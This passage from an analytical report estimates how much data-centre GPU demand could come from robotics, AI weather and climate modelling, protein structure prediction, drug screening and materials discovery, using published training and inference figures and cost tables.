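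Figure runs its model entirely on the robot, while Physical Intelligence runs π0.7 on an H100 off the robot. Robots can tolerate some delay if the model plans far enough ahead. Kadam and Parsa describe a navigation system in which the robot coped with delays of up to six seconds. Spare data-centre GPUs could therefore do some of this computing, though a robot would need to stop safely whenever the connection failed.

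The number of GPUs this would take depends heavily on the model. DreamZero, an NVIDIA model with 14 billion parameters, generates video of the future and derives the robot's movements from it. It originally needed two GB200 GPUs to control one robot in real time. Chiam and colleagues ran it for seven robots on one B300, using several of NVIDIA's methods for speeding it up. They did not check whether the robots would still do their tasks as well, so seven may be too optimistic. Models that do not generate video should allow more robots per GPU, because a GPU can process requests from many robots together.

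The table compares the two approaches, again assuming $50,000 per B300. It leaves out the small computer each robot would still carry.

| Robots a year | Basis | A $4,999 Thor in each robot | Seven robots per B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | Forecast for humanoids in 2026 | $0.3 billion | $0.4 billion |
| 500,000 | Forecast for humanoids in 2030 | $2.5 billion | $3.6 billion |
| 850,000 | Industrial and professional service robots in 2025 | $4.2 billion | $6.1 billion |
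| 1 million | Forecast for advanced robots, early 2030s | $5.0 billion | $7.1 billion |

In the last row, GPUs for robots would come to 1.5% of NVIDIA's current sales. If each robot needed two GPUs, as DreamZero originally did, the same million robots would need $100 billion of GPUs, almost as much as NVIDIA's data-centre sales in the October quarter. Few customers would pay $100,000 to run each robot's model when a complete two-armed research system costs about $20,000. But models could grow faster than engineers can speed them up. Amazon already runs a 62-billion-parameter model on 500 robots, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* (2026).

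Running large models for robots is therefore the most plausible way for robotics to use many data-centre GPUs. If annual humanoid sales grew at a constant rate from 60,000 in 2026 to 500,000 in 2030, companies would sell about 1.1 million robots over the five years. If all of them worked at once and seven shared each B300, they would need about 370,000 H100-equivalents, or 2% of what chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. If each robot needed two B300s, the total would be about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of what chipmakers had sold. Chipmakers sold more than twice that amount in 2025 alone.

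## Weather forecasting and climate modelling

Weather forecasters have decades of global data, which robot developers lack. Weather services also have steady public funding and have long bought supercomputers. Most of those machines have run on CPUs, so adopting AI forecasting models, which run on GPUs, could make weather services new GPU customers. But these models need far less computing per forecast, so weather services could end up needing smaller machines.

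### How a physics model makes a forecast

Numerical weather prediction solves the equations of the atmosphere on a grid. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF, 2025) runs its physics model on a global grid with points 9 kilometres apart. The grid has about 6.3 million columns of air, each with 137 layers, or about 860 million cells. With steps of 7.5 minutes, a ten-day forecast recalculates every cell 1,920 times, which is about 1.7 trillion cell updates.

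Halving the spacing between grid points multiplies this work by about eight. The grid then has twice as many columns in each horizontal direction, or four times as many in total, and the time step has to shrink by about half because the wind crosses a cell in half the time. If the number of layers doubles too, the work grows 16 times. Going from 9 kilometres to 1 kilometre multiplies the work by 9 × 9 × 9, or 729, even with the same number of layers.

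Small errors in a forecast's starting conditions grow until, after a week or two, the forecast is little better than a guess. A single forecast doesn't show how certain it is, so ECMWF also runs an ensemble of about 50 forecasts that start from slightly different conditions. If 40 of the 50 predict a storm in Lisbon, the chance of a storm there is about 80%. Running 50 forecasts takes 50 times as much computing as running one.

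The model also needs a starting state, which ECMWF produces by combining its previous short-range forecast with around 60 million observations from satellites, aircraft, ships and weather stations. This step, called the analysis, takes a lot of computing. In its plan for testing its next supercomputer, ECMWF (2025) divides the computing for its current operations equally between analyses and forecasts.

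### How an AI forecaster learns from past weather

An AI forecaster is a neural network that learns from past weather, instead of from equations, how the weather changes. Most train on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which combines old observations with a physics model. The network typically receives the state of the atmosphere at two moments six hours apart and learns to predict the state six hours after the second.

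*Data-driven weather forecasting* (Clare, 2026) describes two further stages of training for ECMWF's own model, the AIFS. In the first, the AIFS forecasts up to 12 steps in a row, using each prediction as the input for the next, so that it learns to limit the errors that build up over 72 hours. In the second, it trains on recent ECMWF analyses, which it starts from in daily use.

The finished model also runs step by step, with 40 six-hour steps in a ten-day forecast. A typical AI forecaster has grid points a quarter of a degree apart, or about 28 kilometres, and 13 vertical levels. Its ten-day forecast takes about 540 million cell updates, roughly one for every 3,000 in the physics model. The network does more arithmetic per update, but most of it is matrix multiplication, which suits GPUs.

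Early AI weather models often produced blurry maps. If a storm could turn north or south, a network trained to minimise its average error predicts something in between (Rühling Cachay, Watson-Parris and Yu, 2026, *U-Cast*). Newer models instead produce ensembles of forecasts, and many train with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). In the simplest version, the network makes two different forecasts from the same starting point. The score is their average error minus half the difference between them.

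If the two forecasts are 17 and 21 degrees and the temperature turns out to be 20, the average error is 2 and half the difference between the forecasts is also 2, so the score is a perfect 0. If both forecasts had been 18 degrees, the score would have been 2. Varying the forecasts therefore improves the network's score when the weather is uncertain, but varying them too much worsens it, because both forecasts will often be far too high or far too low.

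Training with this method takes more compute because each step needs at least two forecasts. Google DeepMind's GenCast uses diffusion instead. Like a video generator, it refines random noise in many passes, which makes it slow to run.

### What training costs

*Energy-Aware Earth System Science* (Colfescu, Bracco and colleagues, 2026) collects published figures for the hardware and time used to train several early models. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast for four weeks on 32 of Google's TPU v4 chips. Huawei trained each of Pangu-Weather's four networks for 16 days on 192 V100 GPUs. Ryan Keisler's 2022 model, which has a coarser grid, took 5.5 days on one A100.

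Training NVIDIA's FourCastNet 3, from 2025, took much more compute, about 3,400 H100-days plus 320 A100-days. The table gives all of these figures in H100 GPU-hours, converted using the chips' peak 16-bit speeds.

| Model | Grid spacing | Hardware and duration | H100 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keisler's model (2022) | 1° | 1 A100 for 5.5 days | 42 |
| Pangu-Weather (2022) | 0.25° | 192 V100s for 64 days | 37,000 |
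| GraphCast (2022) | 0.25° | 32 TPU v4s for 4 weeks | 6,000 |
| FourCastNet 3 (2025) | 0.25° | 3,400 H100-days and 320 A100-days | 84,000 |
| U-Cast (2026) | 1.5° | under 12 H200-days | under 290 |
| Astra (2026) | 0.25° | 8 H200s for 56 hours | 450 |

Even FourCastNet 3 took little computing to train compared with a large language model. Training Grok 4 took about 4,200 times as much. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could do the part of FourCastNet 3's training that ran on H100s in about 49 minutes.

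Training has since come to require much less computing. Choi and Hong (2026), in *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution*, trained Astra with about a tenth of the computing used for GenCast and matched its accuracy. FourCastNet 3 took nearly 190 times as many GPU-hours as Astra. Part of the saving comes from linking distant parts of the globe by having each region exchange information with only a few others, which the network selects. Comparing every region with every other would have increased the network's arithmetic 4.6-fold. U-Cast saves computing by learning to make single forecasts first, so that training it to produce an ensemble takes only 15% of the total. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (Rauba, Cikojević et al., 2026) reports that GEM-2, a model from the forecasting company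 Salient, trains 20 to 100 times faster than leading models.

These figures cover final training runs and leave out experiments. But even if every month 100 weather centres each trained a model that needed as much compute as FourCastNet 3, they would keep only about 11,500 H100s busy, or 0.06% of the computing power that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025.

### How much energy AI forecasts save

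ECMWF says that the AIFS uses about a thousandth of the energy its physics model needs to make a forecast. The AIFS cuts the time per forecast from about 30 minutes to three, according to Clare. The US weather agency NOAA has used an AI model daily since January 2026. A 16-day forecast from that model takes 0.3% of the computing that NOAA's physics model needs, according to Intelligibberish's *NOAA's AI Weather Models Go Operational, Use 99% Less Computing Power* (2026).

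The saving can be much smaller over a year of use. Rieutord, Mignon and colleagues (2026), in *Energy and carbon footprint considerations for data-driven weather forecasting models*, estimate that AI forecasting models use 21 to 1,273 times less energy than a physics model over that period. This range includes training, which ECMWF's figure does not.

Training can account for most of the energy an AI forecaster uses. Suppose the AI model uses a thousandth of the physics model's energy for each forecast, but only 21 times less over the whole year, including training. Its annual total is then 4.8% of the physics model's. Running the forecasts accounts for 0.1%, so training accounts for the other 4.7%, which is what the physics model uses in 17 days. If the weather service trained the AI model once and used it for five years, the saving would rise from 21-fold to about 97-fold.

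Colfescu and colleagues estimate that training GraphCast took about 2,900 kilowatt-hours of energy and that a five-day forecast takes about 0.0011. Running four forecasts a day for a year would use about 1.6 kilowatt-hours, less than 0.1% of the training energy. They roughly reconstructed the forecast figure from the published running time and hardware, and found no published measurements for any of the AI forecasters they assessed.

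Both comparisons also overstate AI's advantage because the models do different work. Siegert (2026) points out in *Half-precision inference of AI weather prediction models* that AI models usually have coarser grids and longer time steps, and run on faster chips. The AIFS has a 28-kilometre grid. By the eightfold rule, a physics model on that grid would need only about a thirtieth of the computing it needs at 9 kilometres. Some physics models also run much faster on GPUs. The Swiss weather service's model runs 5.5 times faster on a GPU than on an ordinary processor.

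Neither comparison includes the computing used to produce ERA5. Clare puts this at 15 billion of the units ECMWF uses to charge for computing, compared with 180,000 for one physics forecast, so producing ERA5 took as much computing as about 83,000 forecasts. ECMWF had already produced it before the first competitive AI forecasters appeared, so their developers got it for free, but a more detailed replacement would not be free.

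The absolute numbers matter more for GPU demand than the ratios. Choi and Hong found that, on the same workstation GPU, GenCast took 37.5 minutes to produce one 15-day forecast, FourCastNet 3 took 62 seconds and Astra took 36 seconds. Running a 50-member ensemble four times a day with GenCast would need about five of these GPUs running continuously. With Astra, one GPU would finish the day's work in two hours. Siegert found that several models run 1.3 to 3.5 times faster in 16-bit than in 32-bit arithmetic, with almost no loss of accuracy.

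### Accuracy and weaknesses

AI forecasters are now more accurate than the best physics models on many standard measures. Astra beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 98% of 570 combinations of weather variable and forecast length. Its average error in predicting the position of tropical cyclones five days ahead was 146 kilometres smaller than the ensemble's. ECMWF reports gains of up to 20% for the AIFS. Chantry (2026) says in *Modelling and monitoring the Earth System* that AI provides warnings of tropical cyclones 12 hours earlier.

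Many of these tests compare forecasts with ERA5, which is partly the output of a physics model. Comparing forecasts with measurements at individual places can give a different result. *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (Chen, Uebbing and colleagues, 2026) compared wind forecasts with measurements at 12 weather stations among mountains and fjords. The typical error was 2.89 metres a second for ECMWF's physics model, 2.94 for GraphCast and 2.96 for FourCastNet 3. The test probably understates FourCastNet 3's accuracy, because it used one random forecast instead of the average of an ensemble. All three models badly underestimated strong winds, though FourCastNet 3 did best in them.

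Climate change can also make an AI forecaster's training data out of date. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which Pangu-Weather and the first FourCastNet forecast winters that were too cold, as if the climate had not changed in 15 to 20 years. Weather services can correct this at little cost by retraining the models.

Most AI forecasters still depend on a physics model for their starting state, called an analysis. The AIFS starts from the same analysis as ECMWF's physics model. If ECMWF replaced all its physics forecasts with the AIFS, it would still need the half of its operational computing that goes into analyses. ECMWF is also developing a network that forecasts directly from observations. If it became accurate enough, it could remove much of the computing used for analyses too.

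### Larger ensembles and finer grids

Weather services have usually used savings in computing to improve their forecasts. ECMWF cut the running time of its physics model by about 40% by switching from 64-bit to 32-bit arithmetic, and Siegert notes that it used the saving to increase the layers in its ensemble from 91 to 137. Muir (2020) reported that when ECMWF bought its present supercomputer, with five times the performance of the old one, it planned to refine the ensemble's grid from 18 kilometres to 10. By the eightfold rule, the finer grid takes 5.8 times as much computing, so it alone could use up the whole increase.

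*Diffusion-LAM* (2025) also points out that AI lets a weather service produce the same ensemble for less money, or a much larger one on the same budget. But even very large AI ensembles need few GPUs. At Astra's speed, ten workstation GPUs could produce a 1,000-member ensemble every hour. A 3-kilometre grid has about 87 times as many points as a 28-kilometre one. If the work grew in proportion and the time step stayed at six hours, the hourly ensemble would need about 870 GPUs.

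Training on such a fine grid would take more compute. On the same assumption, a 3-kilometre version of FourCastNet 3 would take about 7.3 million H100 GPU-hours to train, or 2% of Grok 4's training compute. Finding the data would be harder, because ERA5 is about ten times too coarse. Developers can fill the gap with physical simulation, but that takes much more compute.

### Simulating the climate at kilometre scale

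A climate model solves similar equations to a weather model, but simulates decades instead of days. To limit computation, most climate models use grids too coarse to show individual thunderstorms and approximate their effects with formulas. A model with cells a few kilometres wide can simulate large storms directly, which makes its rainfall more realistic.

In *HiRO-ACE*, Perkins, Kwa and colleagues (2025) show how AI can reduce but not remove the need for these simulations. They started from an 11-year global simulation on a 3-kilometre grid, which a NOAA laboratory had run on 27,648 processor cores. At 0.12 simulated years per day, the run took about three months and used more than 800 gigajoules of energy.

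Perkins and colleagues then trained two networks on the results. The first simulates the global atmosphere on a 100-kilometre grid, and the second adds rainfall at a spacing of 3 kilometres. On eight H100s, training took seven days for the first and four for the second, about 2,100 GPU-hours in total, and used about 1% as much energy as the simulation. Generating ten years of nearly global rainfall takes another 0.5%. Researchers can therefore produce many alternative decades with less energy than one more simulation would use. The networks are least reliable for the rarest downpours, which were only 73% as intense as in the simulation.

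HiRO-ACE also shows that a large simulation does not necessarily create GPU demand. The part that used 800 gigajoules of energy ran entirely on CPUs, and GPUs ran only the part that used much less.

That is changing as climate scientists adapt their models to GPUs. In 2025 a team led by Daniel Klocke of Germany's Max Planck Institute for Meteorology simulated the atmosphere, land and ocean of the whole Earth on a 1.25-kilometre grid. The model ran on 20,480 GH200 chips, each of which combines an H100-class GPU with an ordinary processor, and simulated 145.7 days for each day of computing.

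At that speed, a 30-year projection would take 75 days and 37 million GPU-hours, about 440 times as many as training FourCastNet 3. If ten climate centres each wanted ten such projections a year, they would need about 420,000 H100s running constantly, or 2% of the computing power sold by the end of 2025. Kilometre-scale simulation could therefore use far more GPUs than AI forecasting.

But climate centres could not afford it at current prices. At $1.43 per GPU-hour, one 30-year projection would cost about $53 million, and all 100 would cost $5.3 billion a year. ECMWF's contract for its current supercomputer was worth $89 million over four years.

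Extra computing also brings diminishing scientific gains. Colfescu and colleagues compared 159 climate models from five generations and found that the error fell by 13.5% each time computing doubled, though some of that improvement came from better science. At that rate, halving the remaining error would take 28 times as much computing. The simulation of rainfall, one of the main reasons for building finer models, improved by only 7% over all five generations.

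### What weather services are buying

ECMWF's present supercomputer shows how few GPUs weather services have needed. According to ECMWF's *Procurement of a High Performance Computing Facility*, it has four systems, each with 1,920 main computing nodes (individual computers within the larger machine). Each node has two ordinary processors, for a total of 15,360. In 2023 the supercomputer also had only 26 nodes with GPUs, according to Abellan. ECMWF added a separate GPU cluster in 2025.

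The replacement, due for installation during 2027, will give GPUs a much larger role. ECMWF's documents for bidders (2025) specify two groups of GPU nodes for running AI forecasting models and a third for large-scale training. Physics forecasts could move to GPUs as well. Lange, Reuter and colleagues adapted most of the atmospheric part of ECMWF's physics model to GPUs (*GPU-adaptation of the IFS for EuroHPC machines*), partly so that more chipmakers could compete for the contract. Before it was fully optimised, the adapted model performed about as well on GPUs as on ordinary processors. ECMWF's forecasts also depend less on double precision than many other simulations do, because they use 32-bit arithmetic.

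Spare GPUs from language-model companies could do only some of this work. *Why ECMWF needs both supercomputing and cloud services* (Modigliani, Palkovič and colleagues, 2026) reports that ECMWF insists on its own machines for daily forecasts because the forecasts have to arrive on time. But ECMWF's *Procurement of a High Performance Computing Facility (HPCF)* allows the training computers to be in another data centre or a public cloud, which could use former language-model GPUs.

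Germany's climate computing centre, DKRZ, has ordered a supercomputer based on NVIDIA's GB200 for 2028, according to ServerNews' *В Германии появится суперкомпьютер на базе NVIDIA GB200 Grace Blackwell* (2026). The Swiss weather service already runs its daily physics forecasts on GPUs. NOAA is weaker evidence for growth in GPU demand, because its AI model needs little computing and its laboratory ran the 3-kilometre simulation on ordinary processors.

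AI is therefore adding to weather services' demand for GPUs, even though it reduces the computing needed for each forecast. Most of the computing it saves would have run on ordinary processors, so makers of those chips have more to lose than GPU makers. Physics models are also moving to GPUs, which adds demand that doesn't depend on AI.

However, public budgets keep the total small. ECMWF's *Computing power is the backbone for sustaining world-leading weather forecasts* calls on governments to invest more in its next supercomputer, which suggests that money limits ECMWF's computing more than a lack of uses does. Suppose 50 weather and climate centres each spent three times as much as ECMWF did on its present machine, half of it on GPUs, and each machine lasted five years. Together they would buy about $1.3 billion of GPUs a year, roughly what NVIDIA sells in a day.

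## Protein structure prediction, drug discovery and materials

Drug companies could afford far more GPUs than weather services can. Roche, a Swiss drugmaker, spends more than $14 billion a year on research, so less than three days of that budget would cover ECMWF's $89 million supercomputer contract. GPUs can now predict a protein's shape, or how tightly a drug will attach to it, in seconds or minutes, but chemists still have to make the drug and doctors have to test it on patients. Materials researchers can also propose new crystals much faster than anyone can make them.

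### From a protein's sequence to its shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, that folds into a particular shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Biologists can read the order of the residues cheaply, but measuring the shape in a laboratory can take months. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind published in 2021, predicts the shape in three steps:

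1. A program searches databases for related proteins and lines up their sequences. If two distant residues tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein.
2. A network fills in a grid with one entry for every pair of residues, describing their relative positions. It checks the entries in threes. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C.
3. A second network turns the grid into coordinates.

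A protein with 400 residues has 160,000 residue pairs, and checking each pair against all 400 residues takes 64 million comparisons. Doubling the protein's length multiplies the comparisons by eight. *TerraBind* (2026) points out that newer models have the same cubic growth.

AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, drugs and other molecules. It replaces the last step with diffusion, which starts with random atom positions and refines them over many passes. The grid stays the same during these passes, so generating several alternative structures from it takes much less computation than running separate predictions. *Blitz* (2026) is designed to speed up the refinement.

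Google DeepMind allows only non-commercial use of AlphaFold 3's parameters, so drug companies need alternatives. The main open ones are OpenFold3, ByteDance's Protenix and Boltz-2, which MIT and the drug company Recursion released in June 2025. *Boltz-2* (Passaro, Corso and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model was slightly more accurate than Protenix but slightly less accurate than AlphaFold 3 on recently measured structures. The best models may now be private. Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs reported in February 2026 that its IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on unfamiliar combinations of proteins and drugs.

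### Training compute

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on 128 TPU v3 cores for about 11 days. AlphaFold 3 took about 20 days on 256 A100s. Both runs were small because these models learn mainly from structures measured in laboratories, and the public archive holds fewer than 300,000 of them. Passaro and colleagues say the limited data is a main reason Boltz-2 predicts structures only a little better than its predecessor.

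Memory can limit training more than arithmetic does, because the grid of residue pairs takes up so much memory. *MegaFold* (2025) describes software that can train on stretches of 768 residues, a length at which standard software runs out of memory.

Scientists know far more protein and DNA sequences than protein shapes, so models trained on sequences can be much larger. ESM3, from the start-up EvolutionaryScale, was trained to fill in hidden parts of 2.78 billion proteins. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute and NVIDIA, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA to predict the next letter. Both count as GPU demand beyond large language models because people use them for biology rather than text.

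As before, the table converts chips by their peak 16-bit speed, and numbers of operations at 40% of an H100's peak.

| Model | Published training compute | H100 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (2021) | 128 TPU v3 cores for 11 days | 2,100 |
| AlphaFold 3 (2024) | 256 A100s for 20 days | 39,000 |
| xTrimoPGLM, protein sequences (2023) | 6 × 10²³ operations | 420,000 |
| ESM3, protein sequences and shapes (2024) | 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations | 750,000 |
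| Evo 2, DNA (2025) | 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations | 1.6 million |
| Grok 4, language (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ operations | 350 million |

Evo 2 took about 40 times as much computing as AlphaFold 3, and Grok 4 took more than 200 times as much as Evo 2.

Biological models are unlikely to close this gap soon. EvolutionaryScale's next model, ESM C, nearly matched the performance of an older protein model with 25 times as many parameters. Pascal Notin, who helped create a standard test of how well models predict the effects of mutations, observed in 2025 that protein sequence models stopped improving on the test beyond a few billion parameters.

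Models that design new proteins are also small. *Emyx* (2026) reports that one of the larger ones, Proteína-Complexa, trained for about a million steps on 48 to 96 A100s. If each step took a second, the run used the equivalent of about 4,200 to 8,400 H100 GPU-hours.

### GPU time per prediction

OpenFold2 is an open copy of AlphaFold 2. NVIDIA's *Performance* gives its running time, in seconds, for four proteins, using five versions of the network for each.

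| Protein length | A100 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 residues | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| 304 residues | 34 | 20 | 23 |
| 562 residues | 74 | 43 | 48 |
| 914 residues | 172 | 97 | 105 |

Tripling a protein's length from 304 to 914 residues makes a prediction take about five times as long on an H100, well below the 27 times implied by cubic growth. Short proteins probably leave much of the GPU idle, and some parts of the calculation grow more slowly than the grid.

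According to NVIDIA's *Performance in OpenFold3 NIM*, an update to OpenFold3 saved seven to eight seconds per prediction on an H100. That made the program about 3.5 times as fast for 186 residues but only 1.15 times as fast for 1,869, so the new times must be about 3 seconds and 50 seconds.

Predicting the structure of a very large group of proteins can take hours. UCSF RBVI's *Speeding up AlphaFold 3 MSA calculation* reports that AlphaFold 3 took about nine minutes for 2,377 residues on a gaming card. The card ran out of memory at 2,808 residues. An A40, an older data-centre GPU with twice the memory, took 41 minutes for 3,176 residues and three hours for 4,330.

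Newer GPUs have little advantage in protein structure prediction. The B200 was slightly slower than the H100 on OpenFold2, although its peak speed is 2.3 times as high. On OpenFold3, it took about 90% as long as the H100. Measuring compute in H100-equivalents therefore greatly overstates what newer chips add to this work, and H100s that language-model companies no longer wanted would suit it almost as well as new chips.

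Even cheap GPUs are competitive on cost. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) measured AlphaFold 3 on inputs of 1,024 tokens, where a token is usually one residue. A prediction took 167 seconds and cost 12 cents on Google's TPU v6e. On an L4, a small data-centre GPU, it took 349 seconds with optimised software but cost only 8 cents.

The search for related proteins usually runs on ordinary processors and can take longer than the GPU work. For the 2,377-residue protein, the search took 16 minutes. *AlphaFast* (Perry, Kim and Romero) moved the search to a GPU and cut the total running time 23-fold, lowering the cost of a prediction to as little as 3.5 cents. This adds GPU work, but mainly by moving it from ordinary processors.

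Researchers also need to predict most protein shapes only once, and Google DeepMind's public database already holds over 200 million. At 20 seconds each, predicting 200 million again would take about 1.1 million H100 GPU-hours, or a year on 127 H100s. Testing many possible drugs on the same protein takes more computing, because each pairing of drug and protein needs its own prediction.

### Simulating how a drug binds

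Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, so chemists want to know how tightly each candidate binds. Docking, the fastest traditional method, takes seconds but is often wrong. It fits a molecule into the protein's pocket in many positions and scores each one with a simple formula.

Molecular dynamics, which is slower and more realistic, simulates the protein, the drug and the surrounding water, often more than 50,000 atoms in all. The program calculates the force on every atom, moves the atoms slightly and repeats, usually in steps of two femtoseconds (two millionths of a billionth of a second). Simulating ten nanoseconds takes 5 million steps. Most of the arithmetic needs only 32-bit precision, so molecular dynamics depends less on double precision than many other simulations do.

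Free-energy perturbation, or FEP, uses these simulations to compare how tightly two drugs bind to a protein. The program gradually turns one molecule into the other, once inside the protein and once in plain water, and calculates the energy each change takes. If the change takes 1.6 kilocalories per mole in the protein and 3.0 in water, the new molecule binds more strongly by 1.4 kilocalories per mole, or roughly ten times as tightly.

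ESMACS, a method from University College London, runs many short simulations of each compound and averages the binding energies. In *Reliability of AI Methods in Drug Discovery*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 25 simulations of ten nanoseconds per compound. On the US supercomputer Frontier, they ran 5,000 simulations at once, each on its own GPU, and finished in under two hours. Each compound took up to 47 GPU-hours.

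### How far Boltz-2 replaces simulation

Boltz-2 predicts how a drug and a protein fit together, then estimates how tightly they bind using a second network trained on millions of laboratory measurements. Wan and colleagues ran Boltz-2 on a GH200 in about 75 seconds per compound. ESMACS, a simulation method, took about 2,000 times as much GPU time on Frontier, though Frontier's GPUs are older. Passaro and colleagues similarly report that Boltz-2 is more than 1,000 times faster than free-energy perturbation (FEP), another simulation method.

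Boltz-2's accuracy varies widely from test to test. Researchers usually measure accuracy by the correlation between predicted and measured binding strengths, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. On a standard set of drug-development problems, Boltz-2 scored 0.62, compared with 0.72 for full simulation, according to R&D World. On eight confidential sets of measurements from Recursion, it scored above 0.55 on only three. Across the four benchmarks that *STORM* (2026) covers, Boltz-2's published scores range from about 0.34 to 0.66.

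Boltz-2 is better at separating binders from non-binders than at ranking the binders. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) reviews a test in which Boltz-2 scored a random binder above a random non-binder about 75% of the time, compared with 58–65% for docking. But its scores hardly depended on the drug's position in the binding pocket or changes to the surrounding residues. This suggests the scores partly reflect a molecule's similarity to those in the training data rather than its interaction with the protein.

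Boltz-2 can still be a useful stand-in for simulation. In *ToolMol* (2026), its predictions for 32 compounds explained 42% of the variation in results from detailed simulations, while docking explained 9%.

Wan and colleagues made a much larger comparison, with 38,482 compounds for two proteins. Boltz-2's predictions had a correlation of 0.45 with ESMACS results for one protein and only 0.24 for the other. Among the 100 compounds Boltz-2 ranked highest for each protein, the correlation was close to zero. Each set of 100 predictions lay within 1 kilocalorie per mole of one another, while two runs on the same compound could differ by 1.5, so the order near the top was mostly noise.

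This comparison uses ESMACS, which some of the researchers developed, as the standard. For one of the proteins, Boltz-2's predictions correlated better with laboratory measurements (0.77) than those from ESMACS did (0.23). Wan and colleagues blame inconsistent measurements and suspect that Boltz-2 memorised similar compounds during training. Inconsistent measurements should lower both scores, so they don't explain the gap well. Memorisation is a better explanation, because even compounds published after Boltz-2's training closely resembled older ones. Boltz-2 probably works well for variations on known drugs but poorly for unfamiliar chemistry.

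Fast predictors can also lead to more simulations. FEP needs a starting structure, which chemists often lack early in a project and Boltz-2 can supply. Passaro and colleagues used Boltz-2 to rank 460,160 compounds for the protein TYK2, then ran FEP simulations on the top ten. The simulations predicted that eight would bind. However, TYK2 is an easy case because both methods had already done well on it.

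### What it costs to screen a million compounds

Running Boltz-2 on a million compounds at 75 seconds each takes about 20,800 GPU-hours. The costs in *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* imply a rental rate of about $2.70 an hour for a TPU v6e in November 2026. That rate is a reasonable guide to GPU prices because the TPU v6e's peak 16-bit speed is close to an H100's. The table applies it to all GPUs, which probably overstates the cost of simulation, since Frontier's GPUs are slower than an H100.

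The assumed laboratory prices are $200 to buy and test a compound that a supplier can make by a standard method, and $3,500 for one that chemists have to work out how to make.

| Step | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Boltz-2 on a million compounds | 20,800 | $56,000 |
| ESMACS on the best 100 | 4,500 | $12,000 |
| Buying and testing 100 standard compounds | | $20,000 |
| Making and testing 100 difficult compounds | | $350,000 |
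| ESMACS on all million compounds | 45 million | $122 million |

For standard compounds, the screen costs more than the laboratory work, but it can still be worth the money. On one benchmark, the 0.5% of compounds that Boltz-2 ranked highest contained 18 times as many binders as a random selection. If one compound in 1,000 binds, 100 compounds from that top group would include about two binders. Finding two at random would require testing about 2,000 compounds, which would cost $400,000.

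Better software will probably reduce the computation the screen needs. NVIDIA reports that its own software runs Boltz-2 at 3.7 times the speed of the standard version for short proteins on a GB200. *TerraBind* saves computation by processing only the part of the protein around the pocket. By the cubic rule, cutting the input from 600 tokens to 200 would reduce the work on the grid 27-fold.

A drug company could spend the savings on screening more compounds, but the benefit would soon shrink. Boltz-2 can't reliably rank its best 100 out of about 20,000 compounds. Searching 10 million would produce more candidates that the model can't reliably rank, while chemists could still test only 100. More laboratory measurements would show which candidates work and provide training data for the next model.

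The time each step takes also suggests that laboratory work is the limit. A thousand GPUs could finish the million-compound screen in 21 hours, but making 100 difficult compounds can take months, and trials in patients then take years. Wan and colleagues note that regulators have not yet approved a drug discovered by AI. Swissinfo's *why Roche's supercomputer is a big deal* reports that Roche abandoned a treatment for lung disease, aimed at a target that AI had identified, after the treatment did worse than a placebo.

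Simulation, by contrast, is still limited by computing power. If 1,000 drug projects a year each ran ESMACS on a million compounds, they would keep about 5 million GPUs like Frontier's busy. Even if an H100 did the work four times as fast, they would need 1.3 million H100s, or more than 6% of the computing power that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. But few projects could justify spending $122 million, or even a quarter of that, before making any compounds.

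### Predicting new materials

Materials researchers want to know whether a proposed crystal would be stable and what properties it would have, both of which depend on its electrons. The exact quantum equations describe all the electrons jointly, so they become impossible to solve for more than a few dozen. Density functional theory, or DFT, works instead with the electron density, a single number at each point in space, and approximates the rest with a formula.

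DFT gives the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom. A program moves the atoms along those forces until they settle. If no mixture of other known compounds made of the same elements has a lower energy, the crystal is probably stable. The calculation usually needs double precision, and the amount of computation grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons.

A learned force model is trained on the results of density functional theory (DFT) calculations to predict the same energies and forces. It mostly considers each atom's neighbours, so doubling the number of atoms only doubles the work. Most of the computation goes into producing the training data. For OMol25, a dataset of molecules that Meta released in 2025, researchers ran over 100 million DFT calculations. The calculations took 6 billion processor-core hours, enough to keep 685,000 cores busy for a year.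 As in weather forecasting, this work ran on CPUs, so it added almost nothing to GPU demand.

Screening with a learned force model is cheap. If a candidate needs 100 adjustments at a tenth of a second each, a million candidates take 2,800 GPU-hours, or about $7,500 at $2.70 an hour.

Researchers used to find candidate materials mostly by swapping elements in known crystals, but generative models now produce candidates directly. Microsoft's MatterGen starts with random atoms and refines their types, their positions and the shape of the repeating unit, guided by a property the user specifies. Its developers requested a very stiff material, with a target of 200 gigapascals, and had one of the candidates synthesized, which measured 169 gigapascals. In 2025 the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt argued that this material had been in the literature since the 1970s and was also in MatterGen's training data.

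### How many predicted materials are real and new

Google DeepMind's GNoME, from 2023, is the best-known large search for new materials. It predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures and predicted that 380,000 of them would be stable, according to Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs*. DeepMind found that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures, equal to about 0.2% of the number predicted to be stable.

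Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory published the computing time for a similar project. They started with 32 million candidates for battery materials, predicted that about half a million would be stable and narrowed those down to 18. The search used about 1,000 cloud computers for less than 80 hours. Even at $5 an hour per computer, that would have cost at most $400,000, or just over a cent per candidate. The researchers then made and tested one family of materials.

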